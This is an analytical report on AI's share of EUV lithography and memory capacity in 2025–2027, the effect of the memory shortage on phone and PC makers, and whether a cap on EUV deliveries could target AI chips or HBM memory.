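wafers = chips ÷ (chips that fit on a wafer × share that work × share that survive packaging)

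Epoch AI estimated the world's supply of wafers by dividing TSMC's revenue from each process by a likely price per wafer, about $20,000 for 3 nm and $17,500 for 5 nm. It then scaled the result up, because TSMC has about 90% of the world's capacity at these nodes. TSMC keeps its wafer counts secret, but Epoch AI's estimates of its 3 nm wafers for 2025 are only 4 to 13% higher than those of SemiAnalysis, Patel's firm, depending on the quarter.

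The fuller dataset behind this work gives AI's share of wafers as about 10% rather than 12%, up from 7% in 2024. The two versions have similar numbers of AI wafers and differ mainly in how many wafers everyone else received. In the 12% version, world supply is 3.2 to 3.5 million wafers, so AI received 380,000 to 420,000. In the fuller dataset, the quarterly figures add up to 3.8 million, so AI received about 380,000.

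The 90% figure covers only HBM, which is one kind of DRAM. SemiAnalysis's memory forecasts imply that HBM makes up about 9% of the DRAM bits customers want in 2026. HBM needs three to four times as much wafer area per bit as other DRAM, so it takes roughly a quarter of DRAM wafers. Even if AI companies buy nearly all the HBM, most DRAM wafers still go to other kinds of DRAM.

AI chips used a modest share of the EUV capacity for logic chips in 2025. Their share of the exposures was probably slightly below their share of the wafers, because most AI accelerators that year were made on 5 nm-class processes, which use fewer EUV layers than 3 nm. Epoch AI concludes that packaging and HBM, not logic wafers, limited AI chip production in 2025.

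### One process in 2026 and 2027

By 2026 logic wafers had become scarce too. SemiAnalysis's *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* (Chiam, Xie and Wang, 2026) estimates that AI will take just under 60% of TSMC's N3 output in 2026 and 86% in 2027.

Much of the gap between these numbers and 10 or 12% comes from the choice of process. Nvidia's Blackwell accelerators use a 5 nm-class process, and their successor, Rubin, uses N3. Google completes its move to N3 in 2026, Amazon's new Trainium3 also uses it, and AMD was already using it. AI's share of N3 would therefore have jumped in 2026 even if these companies had made no more chips than the year before.

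Epoch AI avoids this problem by pooling the 3, 4 and 5 nm processes, and SemiAnalysis's figure can be made roughly comparable. TechNode's *TSMC 3nm capacity still tight, prices seen rising 15%* (2026) gives N3 capacity as 160,000 to 175,000 wafers a month in the second quarter. *TSMC, AI 수요에 첨단 반도체 증산⋯美·日 생산도 확대* (정, 2026) cites Taiwanese press reports that monthly capacity would grow from 120,000 to 130,000 wafers at the end of 2025 to 180,000 at the end of 2026. Together these suggest that TSMC will make about 1.9 million N3 wafers in 2026, of which AI would get 1.1 million on SemiAnalysis's figure. If TSMC also makes as many 5 nm-class wafers as in 2025, about 2.2 million, AI's N3 wafers come to 27% of the pooled total, and Blackwell would raise AI's share further.

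The rest of the gap comes from growth and from differences in what each source counts as AI. Chiam and colleagues include networking chips and host CPUs, the general-purpose processors that work alongside the accelerators. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components* leaves both out, along with accelerators designed by Meta, Microsoft, Tesla, Huawei and several others. This distinction tends to get lost when the figures are repeated. The Decoder's *AI chips are pushing everything else off TSMC's most advanced production lines* reports the 86% as the share that could go to "AI accelerators", a narrower category than the one SemiAnalysis counted. The distinction also matters for a cap, because a quota on AI accelerators would probably not count host CPUs, which also use EUV capacity.

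| Share | Year | Share of what | What counts as AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10–12% (Epoch AI) | 2025 | World's 3–5 nm wafers | Accelerators from four designers |
| About 90% (Epoch AI) | 2025 | World's HBM, by value | Accelerators from four designers |
| Just under 60% (Chiam and colleagues) | 2026 | TSMC's N3 wafers | Accelerators, host CPUs and networking chips |
| 86% (Chiam and colleagues) | 2027, forecast | TSMC's N3 wafers | Accelerators, host CPUs and networking chips |

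Part of the increase forecast for 2027 comes from phone makers moving to N2, TSMC's next process, which also uses EUV, so the forecast doesn't mean that phones will be left with 14% of advanced capacity. The forecast also dates from March 2026, and TSMC has kept adding to its plans since. 정 reports a target of 210,000 N3 wafers a month by mid-2027. *台积电法说会*, 张's account of TSMC's October earnings call, says the company has brought forward its second Arizona factory to the third quarter of 2027 and will add another N3 factory in Tainan in 2028. AI's share would be below 86% if AI demand has grown more slowly than those plans, but nothing public suggests that it has.

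### From gigawatts to machines

None of these shares covers all EUV use, because the same machines also print memory chips. Patel's figures for one gigawatt of Nvidia's Rubin chips include both logic and memory.

| Wafers for one gigawatt | EUV exposures per wafer | Total exposures |
|---|---|---|
| 55,000 of N3 logic | 20 | 1.1 million |
| 6,000 of N5 logic | 10–14 | 0.06–0.08 million |
| 170,000 of DRAM | About 5 | About 0.8 million |
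| All wafers | | About 2 million |

The range for N5 comes from Live in the Future, a blog and a weaker source, but there are so few N5 wafers that it hardly affects the result. The DRAM row is what remains of the 2 million after subtracting the other rows. Memory therefore accounts for about 40% of the EUV work in an AI data centre, which counting only processors would leave out.

A scanner running at 75 wafers an hour with 90% uptime makes about 591,000 exposures a year, so 2 million exposures would occupy 3.4 machines for a year. Patel rounds this up to 3.5. Those machines cost about $1.2 billion, while the gigawatt they make possible costs about $50 billion.

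Patel expects the United States to add roughly 20 gigawatts in 2026. At 3.4 EUV machines per gigawatt, that would take 68 machines, or 23 to 27% of the 250 to 300 that the world had before 2026 deliveries. This derived estimate assumes that every gigawatt uses Rubin chips and that every machine works at the same speed.

TSMC's output provides a partial check on Patel's figure of 20 gigawatts. The 1.1 million N3 wafers that AI gets in 2026 would be enough for 20 gigawatts at 55,000 wafers per gigawatt. The two estimates aren't fully independent, because the 55,000 figure and AI's share of N3 both come from SemiAnalysis, although the capacity figures don't. Patel's figure also covers only the United States, and the N3 wafers don't include Blackwell, which Chiam and colleagues expect to ship in higher volume than Rubin this year. The world total is therefore more likely to be above 20 gigawatts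 than below it.

If AI uses a quarter of EUV capacity, a cap that reduced all EUV work evenly would take three of every four lost exposures from non-AI chips. Cutting AI's exposures by 10% and leaving other chips alone would remove only 2.5% of the world's EUV work. To do that, a regulator would need a way to select the AI exposures.

### How far off the estimate could be

Each row below changes one assumption and keeps the others as they were.

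| Assumption | Machines AI would use | Share of 250–300 machines |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate (20 GW, 75 wafers an hour) | 68 | 23–27% |
| 15 GW a year | 51 | 17–20% |
| 30 GW a year | 101 | 34–41% |
| 50 wafers an hour | 101 | 34–41% |
| 150 wafers an hour | 34 | 11–14% |
| 220 wafers an hour | 23 | 8–9% |
| 25 EUV exposures per N3 wafer | 77 | 26–31% |
| 3 EUV exposures per DRAM wafer | 57 | 19–23% |

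*Derived estimates, based on Patel's example.*

The layer counts matter least. Live in the Future cites an estimate of about 25 EUV layers for N3B, the first version of N3, but Chiam and colleagues write that its successor, N3E, has far fewer. Rubin uses an even later version, so 25 is too high for most AI chips, though it may be right for some Apple processors from 2023.

Throughput matters much more, and the sources' figures for it differ widely. ASML's *Annual Report 2025* rates the current standard machine at 220 wafers an hour, almost three times Patel's 75 and slightly less than the 230 ASML gives elsewhere. If every machine ran at ASML's rated speed, AI would need only about a twelfth of the machines.

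TSMC's production suggests that they don't. Epoch AI's figures imply that TSMC shipped about 1.3 million 3 nm wafers and 2.2 million 5 nm-class wafers in 2025. At 20 exposures per 3 nm wafer and 10 to 14 per 5 nm-class wafer, that is 47 to 56 million exposures. TSMC had 56% of the world's EUV machines in 2023, according to its own figures, as compiled in AnandTech's *TSMC Outlines Path to EUV Success*. Tom's Hardware's *How TSMC managed to increase efficiency of ASML's EUV tools* puts TSMC's total at 130 machines in mid-2024. If TSMC has kept the same 56% share of a world total of up to 300, it now has up to 168.

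At 75 wafers an hour, 130 to 168 machines could make 77 to 99 million exposures a year. The known wafers would use about half to three-quarters of that capacity. The rest could have gone to older EUV processes, the start of N2 production and development work, or the machines could be slower than Patel assumes. At 150 wafers an hour, the known wafers would use only a quarter to a third of capacity, and TSMC would have had little reason to keep buying machines. TSMC may already have had around 200 machines by September 2025, according to Tom's Hardware, which would make a high average speed even less plausible.

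So 75 looks like a better guess than ASML's ratings, and could even be too high. But it is an average, and a company with newer machines or better-tuned processes may run many more wafers through each machine. TSMC says it doubled the number of wafers each machine processes per day between 2019 and 2023.

A range of 15 to 40% for AI's share of EUV capacity in 2026 would cover most of this uncertainty. The upper half seems more likely, because the gigawatts are probably undercounted and the machines are probably not much faster than assumed. AI's share of actual exposures would be even higher, since some machines are always idle, under repair or doing development work.

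The same method gives 35 to 41% for 2027. If TSMC makes about 2.4 million N3 wafers and 86% of them go to AI, that is enough for 38 gigawatts. Producing that much would occupy nearly 130 of the 315 to 365 EUV machines in place at the start of the year. The estimate leaves out AI chips made on other processes. It also assumes that AI systems keep the same balance of logic and memory, but a later version of Rubin will carry about four times as much HBM.

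Patel projects about 700 EUV machines worldwide by the end of the decade, though ASML's newer plans could push the total higher. OpenAI's CEO, Sam Altman, wants 52 gigawatts a year by then, which would take about a quarter of the 700. Patel thinks Anthropic and Google probably each need the same amount. If all three got it, they would use about three-quarters of the world's EUV machines.

### What the other machines print

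Phones still used more of TSMC's 3 nm capacity than AI chips did in 2025. Epoch AI thinks Apple alone probably used more 3 nm wafers than all four AI chip designers combined. In September 2026, *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (Chen, 2026) reported, citing supply-chain sources, that Nvidia and Apple still dominated TSMC's advanced capacity.

N3 has the best public breakdown of any process. SemiAnalysis expects smartphones to take 437,000 N3 wafers in 2026, or about 23% of the estimated total. After AI and smartphones, about 350,000 wafers (18%) would remain, mostly for PC and server CPUs. SemiAnalysis's public figures don't separate PCs from servers, and they include CPUs in AI systems in the AI share.

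The next table extends this to all EUV machines, using Patel's 591,000 exposures per machine. It assumes that the 5 nm-class processes produce about as much as in 2025 and that N2 needs 20 exposures per wafer.

| Use of EUV in 2026 | Exposures (millions) | Equivalent machines |
|---|---|---|
| AI systems, including their memory (20 GW) | 40 | 68 |
| Phone processors on N3 | 9 | 15 |
| PC and server CPUs and other non-AI chips on N3 | 7 | 12 |
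| 5 nm-class chips other than AI accelerators | 20–29 | 34–50 |
| N2, mostly phone processors | Under 22 | Under 37 |
| Everything else, including ordinary DRAM | 40–100 | 70–170 |

*Derived estimates. The last row is whatever remains of 250 to 300 machines.*

The N2 figure is an upper limit because it uses 정's end-of-2026 figure of 90,000 wafers a month for the whole year. The first row treats all AI systems as Rubin, but Blackwell uses older 5 nm-class processes, so some of the 5 nm-class row also belongs to AI. The remaining 5 nm-class chips go into phones, PCs, servers and other products, but TSMC doesn't publish how many wafers each product gets from each process. Epoch AI puts everything outside its four designers into an "Other" category, which mixes Apple's and Qualcomm's chips with unused capacity and errors in the model.

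The last row is the largest gap in the data. It includes ordinary DRAM, processors that Samsung and Intel make on their own processes, older EUV processes, development work and idle time. Depending on the assumptions, it could be about the same size as AI's share or more than twice as large.

Ordinary DRAM probably takes a large share of EUV capacity, but memory makers don't publish how many EUV exposures each type of DRAM needs or how many wafers of each type they make. It is also uncertain how much DRAM goes to each group of buyers. Chiam and colleagues calculate that halving shipments of consumer devices would release 14% of DRAM demand in 2026, which implies that phones, PCs and other consumer devices take about 28%. In the same month, Patel said that they account for more than half. Part of the difference may arise because the cuts would fall mostly on cheap phones, which contain less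 memory than expensive ones. Both estimates are shares of memory bits, not of EUV exposures.

ASML's sales figures don't show how much EUV capacity goes to AI chips. Memory makers accounted for 51% of its system sales in the first quarter of 2026, according to Wccftech's *ASML Sees Memory Chip Orders Explode Past Logic for the First Time*, but that figure covers all its machines, including DUV. It also covers only new purchases, while current EUV use depends mostly on machines bought in earlier years. Chipmakers know which wafers go through which scanner, so a regulator with access to their records could calculate the share.

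## Who loses when chip capacity is scarce

A uniform cap would leave chipmakers to decide which customers get fewer chips. They have recently had to make the same decision about memory, because AI data centres, phone makers and PC makers together want more DRAM than factories can produce. So far AI companies have kept buying more, while phone and PC makers have cut production and raised prices.

### The memory shortage of 2025–2026

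Large buyers get most of their DRAM on contracts whose prices usually change every quarter. Memory prices rose by about 90% in the first quarter of 2026, according to *New Momentum, Old Problems* from CSIS, a Washington think tank. 东方财富网's *机构：预估Q4 DRAM合约价环比涨20%* (2026) puts DRAM's further rise in the second quarter at about 80%.

The increases have since become much smaller. TrendForce, a Taiwanese market research firm, forecast 13 to 18% for the third quarter (TechNews, *3Q26 記憶體價格持續受 AI server 需求支撐，惟因消費端壓力擴大、高基期影響，漲幅收斂*, 2026) and 10 to 15% for the fourth (蘇, *記憶體漲價潮再起 DRAM、NAND第4季同步上漲*, 2026). 东方财富网 gives higher figures, 40% and 20%. The lower figures look more reliable because the research firm IDC also found only a low double-digit rise in phone makers' memory costs in the third quarter. Even so, IDC's *Global Smartphone Shipments Drop Record High of 22% in Q3 2026* (2026) puts those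 costs about 350% above last year's.

EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026) reports that TrendForce expects prices to rise 5 to 10% in the first quarter of 2027, 3 to 8% in the second, and 0 to 5% in each of the last two. Ordinary DRAM would then be 8 to 31% more expensive at the end of 2027 than at the end of 2026. Some buyers may not get enough at any price. Han's *DRAM price gains fall short as supply shrinks up to 50%* (2026) cites industry sources who expect supply from the leading manufacturers to shrink by 30 to 50% over the next two or three quarters. Total DRAM capacity is still growing, so this forecast probably refers to the supply left for customers without long contracts.

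Phone makers shipped 255.3 million phones in the third quarter of 2026, according to the research firm IDC. That was 22% fewer than a year earlier and the steepest fall IDC has recorded. Omdia, another research firm, counted almost the same number. The decline varied widely by company. According to Omdia's figures in Semiconductor Today's *Smartphone shipments fall 20% year-on-year in Q3*, Apple shipped as many phones as a year before and Samsung 5% fewer, while Xiaomi's shipments fell by 29% and OPPO's by 39%.

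IDC's forecast of 2 December expects the decline to continue through 2027.

| | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phones shipped | 1,267 million | 1,090 million | 953 million |
| Average phone price | $455 | $585 | $682 |
| PCs shipped | 297 million | 256 million | 227 million |

*IDC's forecasts. The 2025 column, the 2026 price and the 2026 PC figure are worked back from its percentages.*

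The phone totals come from 快科技's *14年来首次！2027年全球手机出货量跌破10亿部* (2026), and the average price for 2027 comes from Gangwar's *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more* (2026). Based on these figures, people would spend about 13% more on phones in 2027 than in 2025 and get 25% fewer of them.

Cheap phones account for the whole expected decline. Makers shipped 533 million phones priced under $200 in 2025, and IDC expects about 180 million in 2027, according to GeekRadar's *IDC cuts its 2027 forecast for sub-$200 phones by about 105 million* (2026). That is a fall of about 353 million, while the whole market shrinks by 314 million, so shipments of phones above $200 would rise slightly. Some of those will be models that sold for less than $200 before their makers raised the price.

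The loss of cheap models also explains much of the rise in the average price, which would go up even if no phone became more expensive. But phone makers are raising prices too, and Gangwar reports that IDC expects increases of 10 to 30%. Phone makers are also putting less memory in each phone and withdrawing models that earn little, according to a Counterpoint Research forecast relayed in IANS's *Global smartphone shipments projected to fall 14 pc in 2026* (2026).

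IDC forecasts that PC shipments will also fall, by 13.9% in 2026 and another 11.2% in 2027, according to InternetUA's *Смартфони можуть стати розкішшю* (2026). That would be the lowest level since 2005, according to TechSpot's *PC shipments are headed for their lowest level since 2005* (2026). Games consoles depend on the same factories. The PlayStation 5 and Xbox Series X use GDDR6, a type of graphics memory. 蘇 reports that suppliers are cutting GDDR6 production and gradually leaving that market, while graphics memory prices keep rising.

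### Patel's forecast and the price of an iPhone

In March 2026 Patel said that phone sales might drop to 800 million in 2026 and to 500 or 600 million in 2027. His 2026 figure was much too low. IDC now expects 1.09 billion, and if fourth-quarter shipments are similar to the third quarter's, makers had already shipped more than 800 million phones by the end of September. A forecast that Chiam and colleagues at Patel's own firm published that March was closer to current estimates. Their base case was a 10 to 15% fall in consumer shipments, and IDC and Counterpoint both now expect phone shipments to fall by about 14%.

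Forecasts for 2026 have become a little milder since the summer. *Smartphone Shipments Set for Record 16.7% Drop in 2026* (Popal, Jeronimo and Reith, 2026) gave IDC's August forecast, which IDC replaced in December. Forecasters disagree more about 2027, with IDC expecting a further 12.6% fall and Counterpoint 6%, but neither forecast comes close to 600 million phones.

Patel was right about which phones would suffer most, and an example from the same interview helps explain why. An iPhone has about 12 gigabytes of DRAM. At the old price of $3 to $4 per gigabyte, that cost Apple $36 to $48. At $12 it costs $144, an increase of about $100. Flash storage has also become more expensive, and Patel puts the total increase at about $150. He then says buyers will pay $250 more, which follows from these numbers only if Apple adds a large margin of its own.

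An extra $100 for DRAM is 10% of the price of a $1,000 phone. For a $150 phone with 4 gigabytes, the extra cost would be $32 to $36, which is over 20% of the phone's price and probably more than its maker earns on it. The prices in the example are also out of date. If DRAM that cost $3 to $4 per gigabyte had risen by the 350% that IDC reports, it would now cost $14 to $18 per gigabyte, and the iPhone's 12 gigabytes would cost $160 to $215.

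### Why AI companies get the chips

AI companies can pay more for a chip because they earn more from it. By Patel's figures, a gigawatt of data-centre capacity takes 55,000 N3 wafers and rents for $10 to $13 billion a year. That is $180,000 to $240,000 of rent per wafer each year, or around $1 million over five years. A wafer that yields 500 phone processors goes into $500,000 worth of $1,000 phones, or $150,000 worth of $300 phones. These figures are a rough guide to what each buyer could bid, because the revenue also has to cover everything else in the data centre or the phone. They suggest that Apple could compete for N3 wafers much longer than a company selling mid-range phones.

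The big cloud companies' budgets show how much they are willing to pay for memory. TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar; DRAM and NAND Flash to Account for 68%* (2026) forecasts that their capital spending will rise by 98% in 2026 and by another 50% in 2027, with memory's share growing from 47% in 2026 to 68% in 2027. They would therefore spend 2.2 times as much on memory in 2027 as in 2026, and about 9% less on everything else. So the shortage does cost AI companies something, since money spent on expensive memory can't buy processors or buildings.

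AI companies also commit for longer than phone makers. Patel says Apple's memory contracts last from three months to a year, and makers of cheaper phones have generally not signed long-term agreements. Nvidia had $90 billion of long-term contracts in March and was negotiating three-year deals with memory makers. A memory maker deciding whether to build a factory would prefer a customer who promises to buy for three years. By December, multi-year agreements and existing AI orders took up about half of available memory capacity, according to 快科技.

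Memory makers don't always favour AI chips. By March ordinary DRAM had become as profitable as HBM, and Chiam and colleagues expected that AI companies would have to offer more before manufacturers switched more wafers to HBM. But much ordinary DRAM goes into servers, including AI servers, so this didn't help phone makers much. 蘇 reports that manufacturers are still moving capacity from phone memory to server memory.

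The market for logic chips works somewhat differently, because TSMC chooses among its customers instead of simply selling to the highest bidder. Chiam and colleagues say AI customers have "clear priority over consumer electronics". Those customers order larger chips that sell for more, and have been the main source of TSMC's growth. Yet Patel says TSMC would rather give wafers to server CPUs than to AI accelerators, because it expects demand for CPUs to be steadier. Patel also doubts that TSMC would push Apple out of its N2 process, though it might give Apple slightly less than it orders.

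Some AI companies lose out as well. When Google asked TSMC for more capacity, TSMC could offer only 5 to 10% more for 2026, because Nvidia had placed firm orders much earlier. AI companies as a group are still short of chips, so a smaller total supply would probably slow them somewhat. But a 10% cut in EUV work would probably reduce AI chip output by much less than 10% at first, because consumer products would absorb most of the cut. The shortage is therefore evidence against the assumption, made by supporters of a uniform cap, that AI chip output would fall by close to 10%.

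The gain to AI from taking phone wafers is modest compared with the loss to phones. Chiam and colleagues calculate that moving a quarter of phones' N3 wafers to AI would allow about 0.7 million more Rubin GPUs. Those 109,000 wafers would support about two gigawatts of capacity, a tenth of what Patel expects the United States to add in 2026. Phone makers would lose 55 million processors, at 500 per wafer.

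### How far the comparison holds

The memory shortage shows who wins when chips are scarce, but a lack of EUV machines didn't cause it. Patel attributes it mainly to a lack of factory space. Memory makers lost money in 2023 and stopped building factories. They started again when prices recovered, but a factory takes about two years to build, so there will be little new space for machines until late 2027 or 2028. TSMC is short of factory space too. Patel expects EUV machines to become the main limit only in 2028 or 2029.

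ASML doesn't expect to meet demand in 2027 or 2028, so some chipmakers evidently expect to have room for extra machines. If they turn out not to have room, a delivery cap that began in 2027 might do little at first.

The present shortage should end when the new factories open, which IDC expects in the second half of 2028 at the earliest, although CSIS reports a broad expectation that it will last well into the 2030s. If deliveries stopped completely, those factories would open without new EUV machines. A news item from 凤凰网 estimates that ASML's deliveries will add 5% to memory capacity in 2026 and 10% in 2027, while the required capacity in bits grows by 29% and 32%. It gives no source, and supply in bits can also grow through improved designs that put more bits on each wafer. If the figures are roughly right, stopping deliveries would remove a useful part of the growth in supply, but it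 would not be the only reason for a shortage.

An EUV cap would hurt the makers of some of the cheapest phones mainly through memory, because those phones use 12 nm processors, which need no EUV. Makers of expensive phones would have trouble getting processors as well, but they can better afford scarce wafers.

### If deliveries stopped at 300 machines

Suppose that deliveries stop when the world has 300 EUV machines and that AI is using 75 of them, based on the earlier estimate of a quarter. If AI companies then outbid other buyers and double their use to 150, the machines left for other products fall from 225 to 150, a loss of one third. The cap hasn't slowed AI companies in this case, because they got all the capacity they wanted.

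AI's use could plausibly double, since the earlier estimates put it at 68 machines in 2026 and nearly 130 in 2027. If the stop came at the end of 2026, when the world may have 315 to 365 machines, non-AI chips would lose 26 to 31% of their EUV capacity. Phones and PCs could lose more, because the 225 machines also print server chips and do development work. If chipmakers refused to cut the work done by 75 of them, consumer products would keep only 75 of the other 150 and lose half their EUV capacity.

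The next table changes one or two assumptions at a time. It counts capacity in machines of today's speed.

| Case | AI's use | Left for other products | Change from 225 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI doubles and outbids everyone | 150 | 150 | −33% |
| Everyone gets 80% of what they want | 120 | 180 | −20% |
| AI doubles, scanners run 15% faster | 150 | 195 | −13% |
| AI doubles, scanners run 25% faster | 150 | 225 | None |
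| AI doubles, 20 machines' worth of processors move to DUV | 150 | 150, plus 20 on DUV | −24% |
| AI doubles twice, scanners run 25% faster | 300 | 75 | −67% |

Faster scanners help most. If ASML's upgrades gave older machines the full speed of its current model, upgrading about 170 of the 300 would add 25% to total capacity and offset AI's first doubling. This works only if the rule allows upgrades and AI companies don't buy the extra capacity. Even then, the relief is temporary, as the last row shows.

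That row also contains the best reply from supporters of a cap, which is that AI can grow at the expense of other products only until those products can give up no more capacity. Patel thought in March that phones and PCs had almost reached that point, though phone makers have cut further since. If AI's use doubled every year, AI would need all 300 machines after two years, and from then on the cap would limit it directly. But by then phone and PC makers would have lost most of their EUV capacity, so a uniform cap would hurt consumers before it slowed AI.

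### Falling back on DUV and keeping phones longer

Some consumer processors could go back to 7 nm processes that use only DUV. In the interview, Patel is sceptical of this option for AI chips. Large AI models run on many chips at once (DeepSeek used 160 GPUs for one of its models), and data moves far more slowly between chips than within one. Older processes fit less computing power on each chip, so more data has to move between chips.

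A phone processor works alone, so it avoids most of that problem. Made on an older process, it would be larger, drain the battery faster and run demanding apps more slowly, but people could still make calls, send messages and watch videos. DUV is therefore a better substitute for EUV in phones than in AI. Switching to DUV would be easiest for mid-range phones, whose buyers care more about price than speed.

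Huawei shows that selling phones with processors made without EUV can work commercially. It can't buy processors from TSMC, so it relies on Chinese factories that have no EUV machines. Counterpoint expects Huawei's phone shipments to grow by 12% in 2026 while the market shrinks by 14%, according to IT之家's *Counterpoint：预计2027年全球智能手机出货再降6%* (2026). The article attributes this to Huawei's position in China, its domestic components and progress at HiSilicon, its chip design arm. This is encouraging for other phone makers, but Huawei has unusually loyal customers at home, and Counterpoint expects its sales to fall in 2027.

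Other phone makers couldn't switch to DUV quickly. They would have to redesign their processors, which takes more than a year, and find factories with enough spare DUV capacity to print some layers several times. They would also still need memory.

People can also keep their phones for longer. If the number of phone owners stays the same, yearly sales depend on how long each phone lasts. A one-third loss of phone chips therefore needn't leave anyone without a phone if people who would replace their phones every three years keep them for four and a half. For the 25% fall that IDC expects between 2025 and 2027, they would have to keep them for four years.

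IDC says that many buyers are already keeping their phones longer as prices rise, and Counterpoint expects more people to buy refurbished ones. Making do this way is a mild inconvenience for someone with a working two-year-old phone. These options help much less when someone has never owned a smartphone or their phone has just broken, especially in poorer countries where most buyers choose cheap models.

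### Restrictions on Chinese memory makers

The Match Act, the bill in the US Congress that would restrict ASML's sales to China, could also make memory scarcer. CSIS warns that it could reduce production at China's two main memory makers, CXMT (DRAM) and YMTC (flash storage), which rely heavily on ASML's machines. CSIS expects that a sudden end to deliveries or servicing would cut their capacity and put further pressure on the prices of consumer devices and servers.

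CSIS doesn't estimate how much prices would rise, and the bill concerns DUV machines. The CSIS analysis is still useful for judging an EUV cap because it shows that ending service for installed machines, like ending deliveries, can reduce supply. The effect would also reach beyond China. CSIS writes that the disruption could affect both American cloud companies and consumer electronics makers, and that data centres will account for 70% of memory demand in 2026. If memory became scarcer, data centres would bid against phone makers for it.

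An EUV cap alone would leave CXMT and YMTC free to expand, because they make their chips without EUV. Phone makers that lost memory supplies from Samsung or SK Hynix could buy more from China, if CXMT increased its output and the phone makers' own governments allowed it. Phone makers would have much less chance of doing so if the Match Act were also in force.

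## Whether AI memory can be separated from ordinary memory

A regulator could shield phones and PCs from part of a cap by exempting ordinary DRAM and limiting only the memory made for AI, most obviously high-bandwidth memory (HBM). A finished HBM stack is easy to recognise, but manufacturers do almost all the EUV work before an HBM wafer looks any different from an ordinary DRAM wafer. AI data centres also use a great deal of ordinary DRAM, and one of the three big manufacturers makes its HBM without EUV.

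### How HBM is made

All DRAM stores each bit as electric charge in a capacitor. SemiAnalysis's *The Memory Wall* describes capacitors about 1,000 nanometres tall and a few tens of nanometres wide that each hold about 40,000 electrons when freshly written. HBM has the same kind of cell as DDR5, the standard memory of PCs and servers. Manufacturers make both with the same families of process, which use EUV for some of the finest patterns.

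The processes for AI and ordinary memory diverge when the manufacturer adds through-silicon vias, the copper-filled holes that carry power and data up through a stack of chips. Silicon Semiconductor's *Making sure that AI and High Bandwidth Memory stack up* describes how a plasma etches deep, narrow holes into the silicon, other machines line them with oxide and a thin seed layer, and electroplating fills them with copper. According to ServeTheHome's *SK hynix HBM Packaging at Hot Chips 2026* (2026), SK Hynix presented a sequence in which the upper metal wiring comes after the vias. That wiring is coarser than the layers beneath it, so nearly all the EUV exposures probably come before the vias.

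Next the manufacturer thins the wafer from the standard 775 micrometres to roughly 30 to 50, according to TrendForce. To do this, it attaches the wafer to a temporary carrier and grinds the wafer down until the ends of the vias show. It then adds solder bumps to both sides, cuts the wafer into individual chips, called dies, and stacks 8, 12 or 16 of them on a base die, which handles communication with the processor. After testing, a packaging company mounts the stack next to the processor on a slab containing very fine wiring.

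| Step | EUV exposures | What an inspector could see |
|---|---|---|
| Memory cells and finest wiring | Nearly all | A wafer much like any other DRAM wafer, printed with different masks |
| Through-silicon vias | None | Thousands of copper-filled holes in each die |
| Thinning and bumps | None | Very thin wafers with bumps on both sides |
| Base die | Some, if made with a process such as N5 | A separate wafer of logic chips |
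| Stacking and testing | None | A finished HBM stack |
| Mounting beside a processor | None | An AI accelerator |

An inspector who examined only the wafers would therefore identify HBM too late to stop the EUV exposures. HBM and DDR5 use different masks from the start, because an HBM die needs room for its vias and far more data connections, so a manufacturer can't print a wafer with DDR5 masks and turn it into HBM afterwards. Inspectors who knew which masks belonged to which product could classify a wafer before its first exposure.

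Even without the masks, inspectors could enforce a yearly limit by counting the wafers that receive vias and multiplying by the number of EUV exposures per wafer. They would have to correct for the top die of each stack, which needs no vias and has bumps on only one side (Patel, Xie and Bennett, 2025, *Scaling the Memory Wall*). In a 12-high stack, the count would otherwise miss one memory die in 12.

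The base die makes it harder to count the EUV exposures used for AI memory. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC to build base dies for HBM4 memory* reports that TSMC planned to make base dies for HBM4, the newest generation, with its 12 nm and 5 nm processes. The 12 nm process needs no EUV, but the 5 nm process takes 10 to 14 exposures per wafer. If the memory dies are the same size as the base die and take five exposures per wafer, a 5 nm base die adds about 20% to the EUV work in a 12-high stack. Inspectors who visited only memory factories would miss this work because it happens at a logic factory.

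### How much EUV each manufacturer uses

DRAM makers call their recent processes 1a, 1b and 1c, though Micron calls its own 1-alpha, 1-beta and 1-gamma. Samsung announced in 2021 that it was using five EUV layers in its 1a process. SK Hynix used EUV for one layer of 1a that year and has added more since. The trade press has reported five or six layers in its 1c process. Micron used only DUV for 1-alpha and 1-beta and introduced EUV with 1-gamma, which it began shipping in 2025.

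| | First of these processes with EUV | Process for the memory dies in HBM4 | EUV in those dies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samsung | 1a | 1c | Yes |
| SK Hynix | 1a | 1b | Yes |
| Micron | 1-gamma | 1-beta | None |

SK Hynix and Samsung rely on EUV for HBM3E and HBM4. Wccftech says Micron does too, but Micron announced in 2025 that it was building HBM4 with its 1-beta process, which does not use EUV.

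At Micron, an EUV cap could therefore do the opposite of what its supporters want. The company was already shipping phone memory made with 1-gamma and had approved DDR5 made with it, according to Micron's *Fiscal Q1 2026 Earnings Call Prepared Remarks* (2025). It expected 1-gamma to supply most of its DRAM bits in the second half of 2026. A shortage of EUV would reduce Micron's output of phone and PC memory but not of HBM, at least until it moved HBM to a newer process. Exempting ordinary DRAM would protect phone and PC memory, but the cap would then not limit Micron's memory production.

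Micron's HBM also suggests that the earlier estimate of five EUV exposures per DRAM wafer is somewhat high for AI memory. Using three instead would lower AI's estimated share of EUV machines by about four percentage points.

### Why HBM takes three to four times the wafers

HBM uses more wafer area per gigabyte than DDR5, and the gap is growing. In December 2025 Micron said the ratio was three to one and would rise with each generation. By June 2026 it was above three to one, according to S&P Global (2026), and Chiam and colleagues expect it to reach nearly four to one with HBM4 and go higher with HBM4E.

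HBM needs more area per bit than ordinary memory, partly because its vias take up space. Patel, Xie and Bennett compare a DDR4 chip from SK Hynix, which stores 0.296 gigabits per square millimetre, with the company's HBM3, which stores 0.16. On those figures, HBM3 needs 1.85 times the area for the same number of bits.

The figure would rise from 1.85 to 3 only if manufacturers also lost a good deal of HBM to defects. A 12-high stack needs 12 bonds, so if each bond succeeds 99% of the time, 89% of stacks come out intact. Bonding failures at that rate explain only a small part of the gap. Patel and colleagues think defects in the dies themselves are a bigger problem, partly because the vias have to deliver enough power all the way up the stack. HBM4 is even harder to make, because it has twice as many data connections as HBM3E and Nvidia wants each to run at about 11 gigabits a second, a speed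 that manufacturers struggle to reach with acceptable yields.

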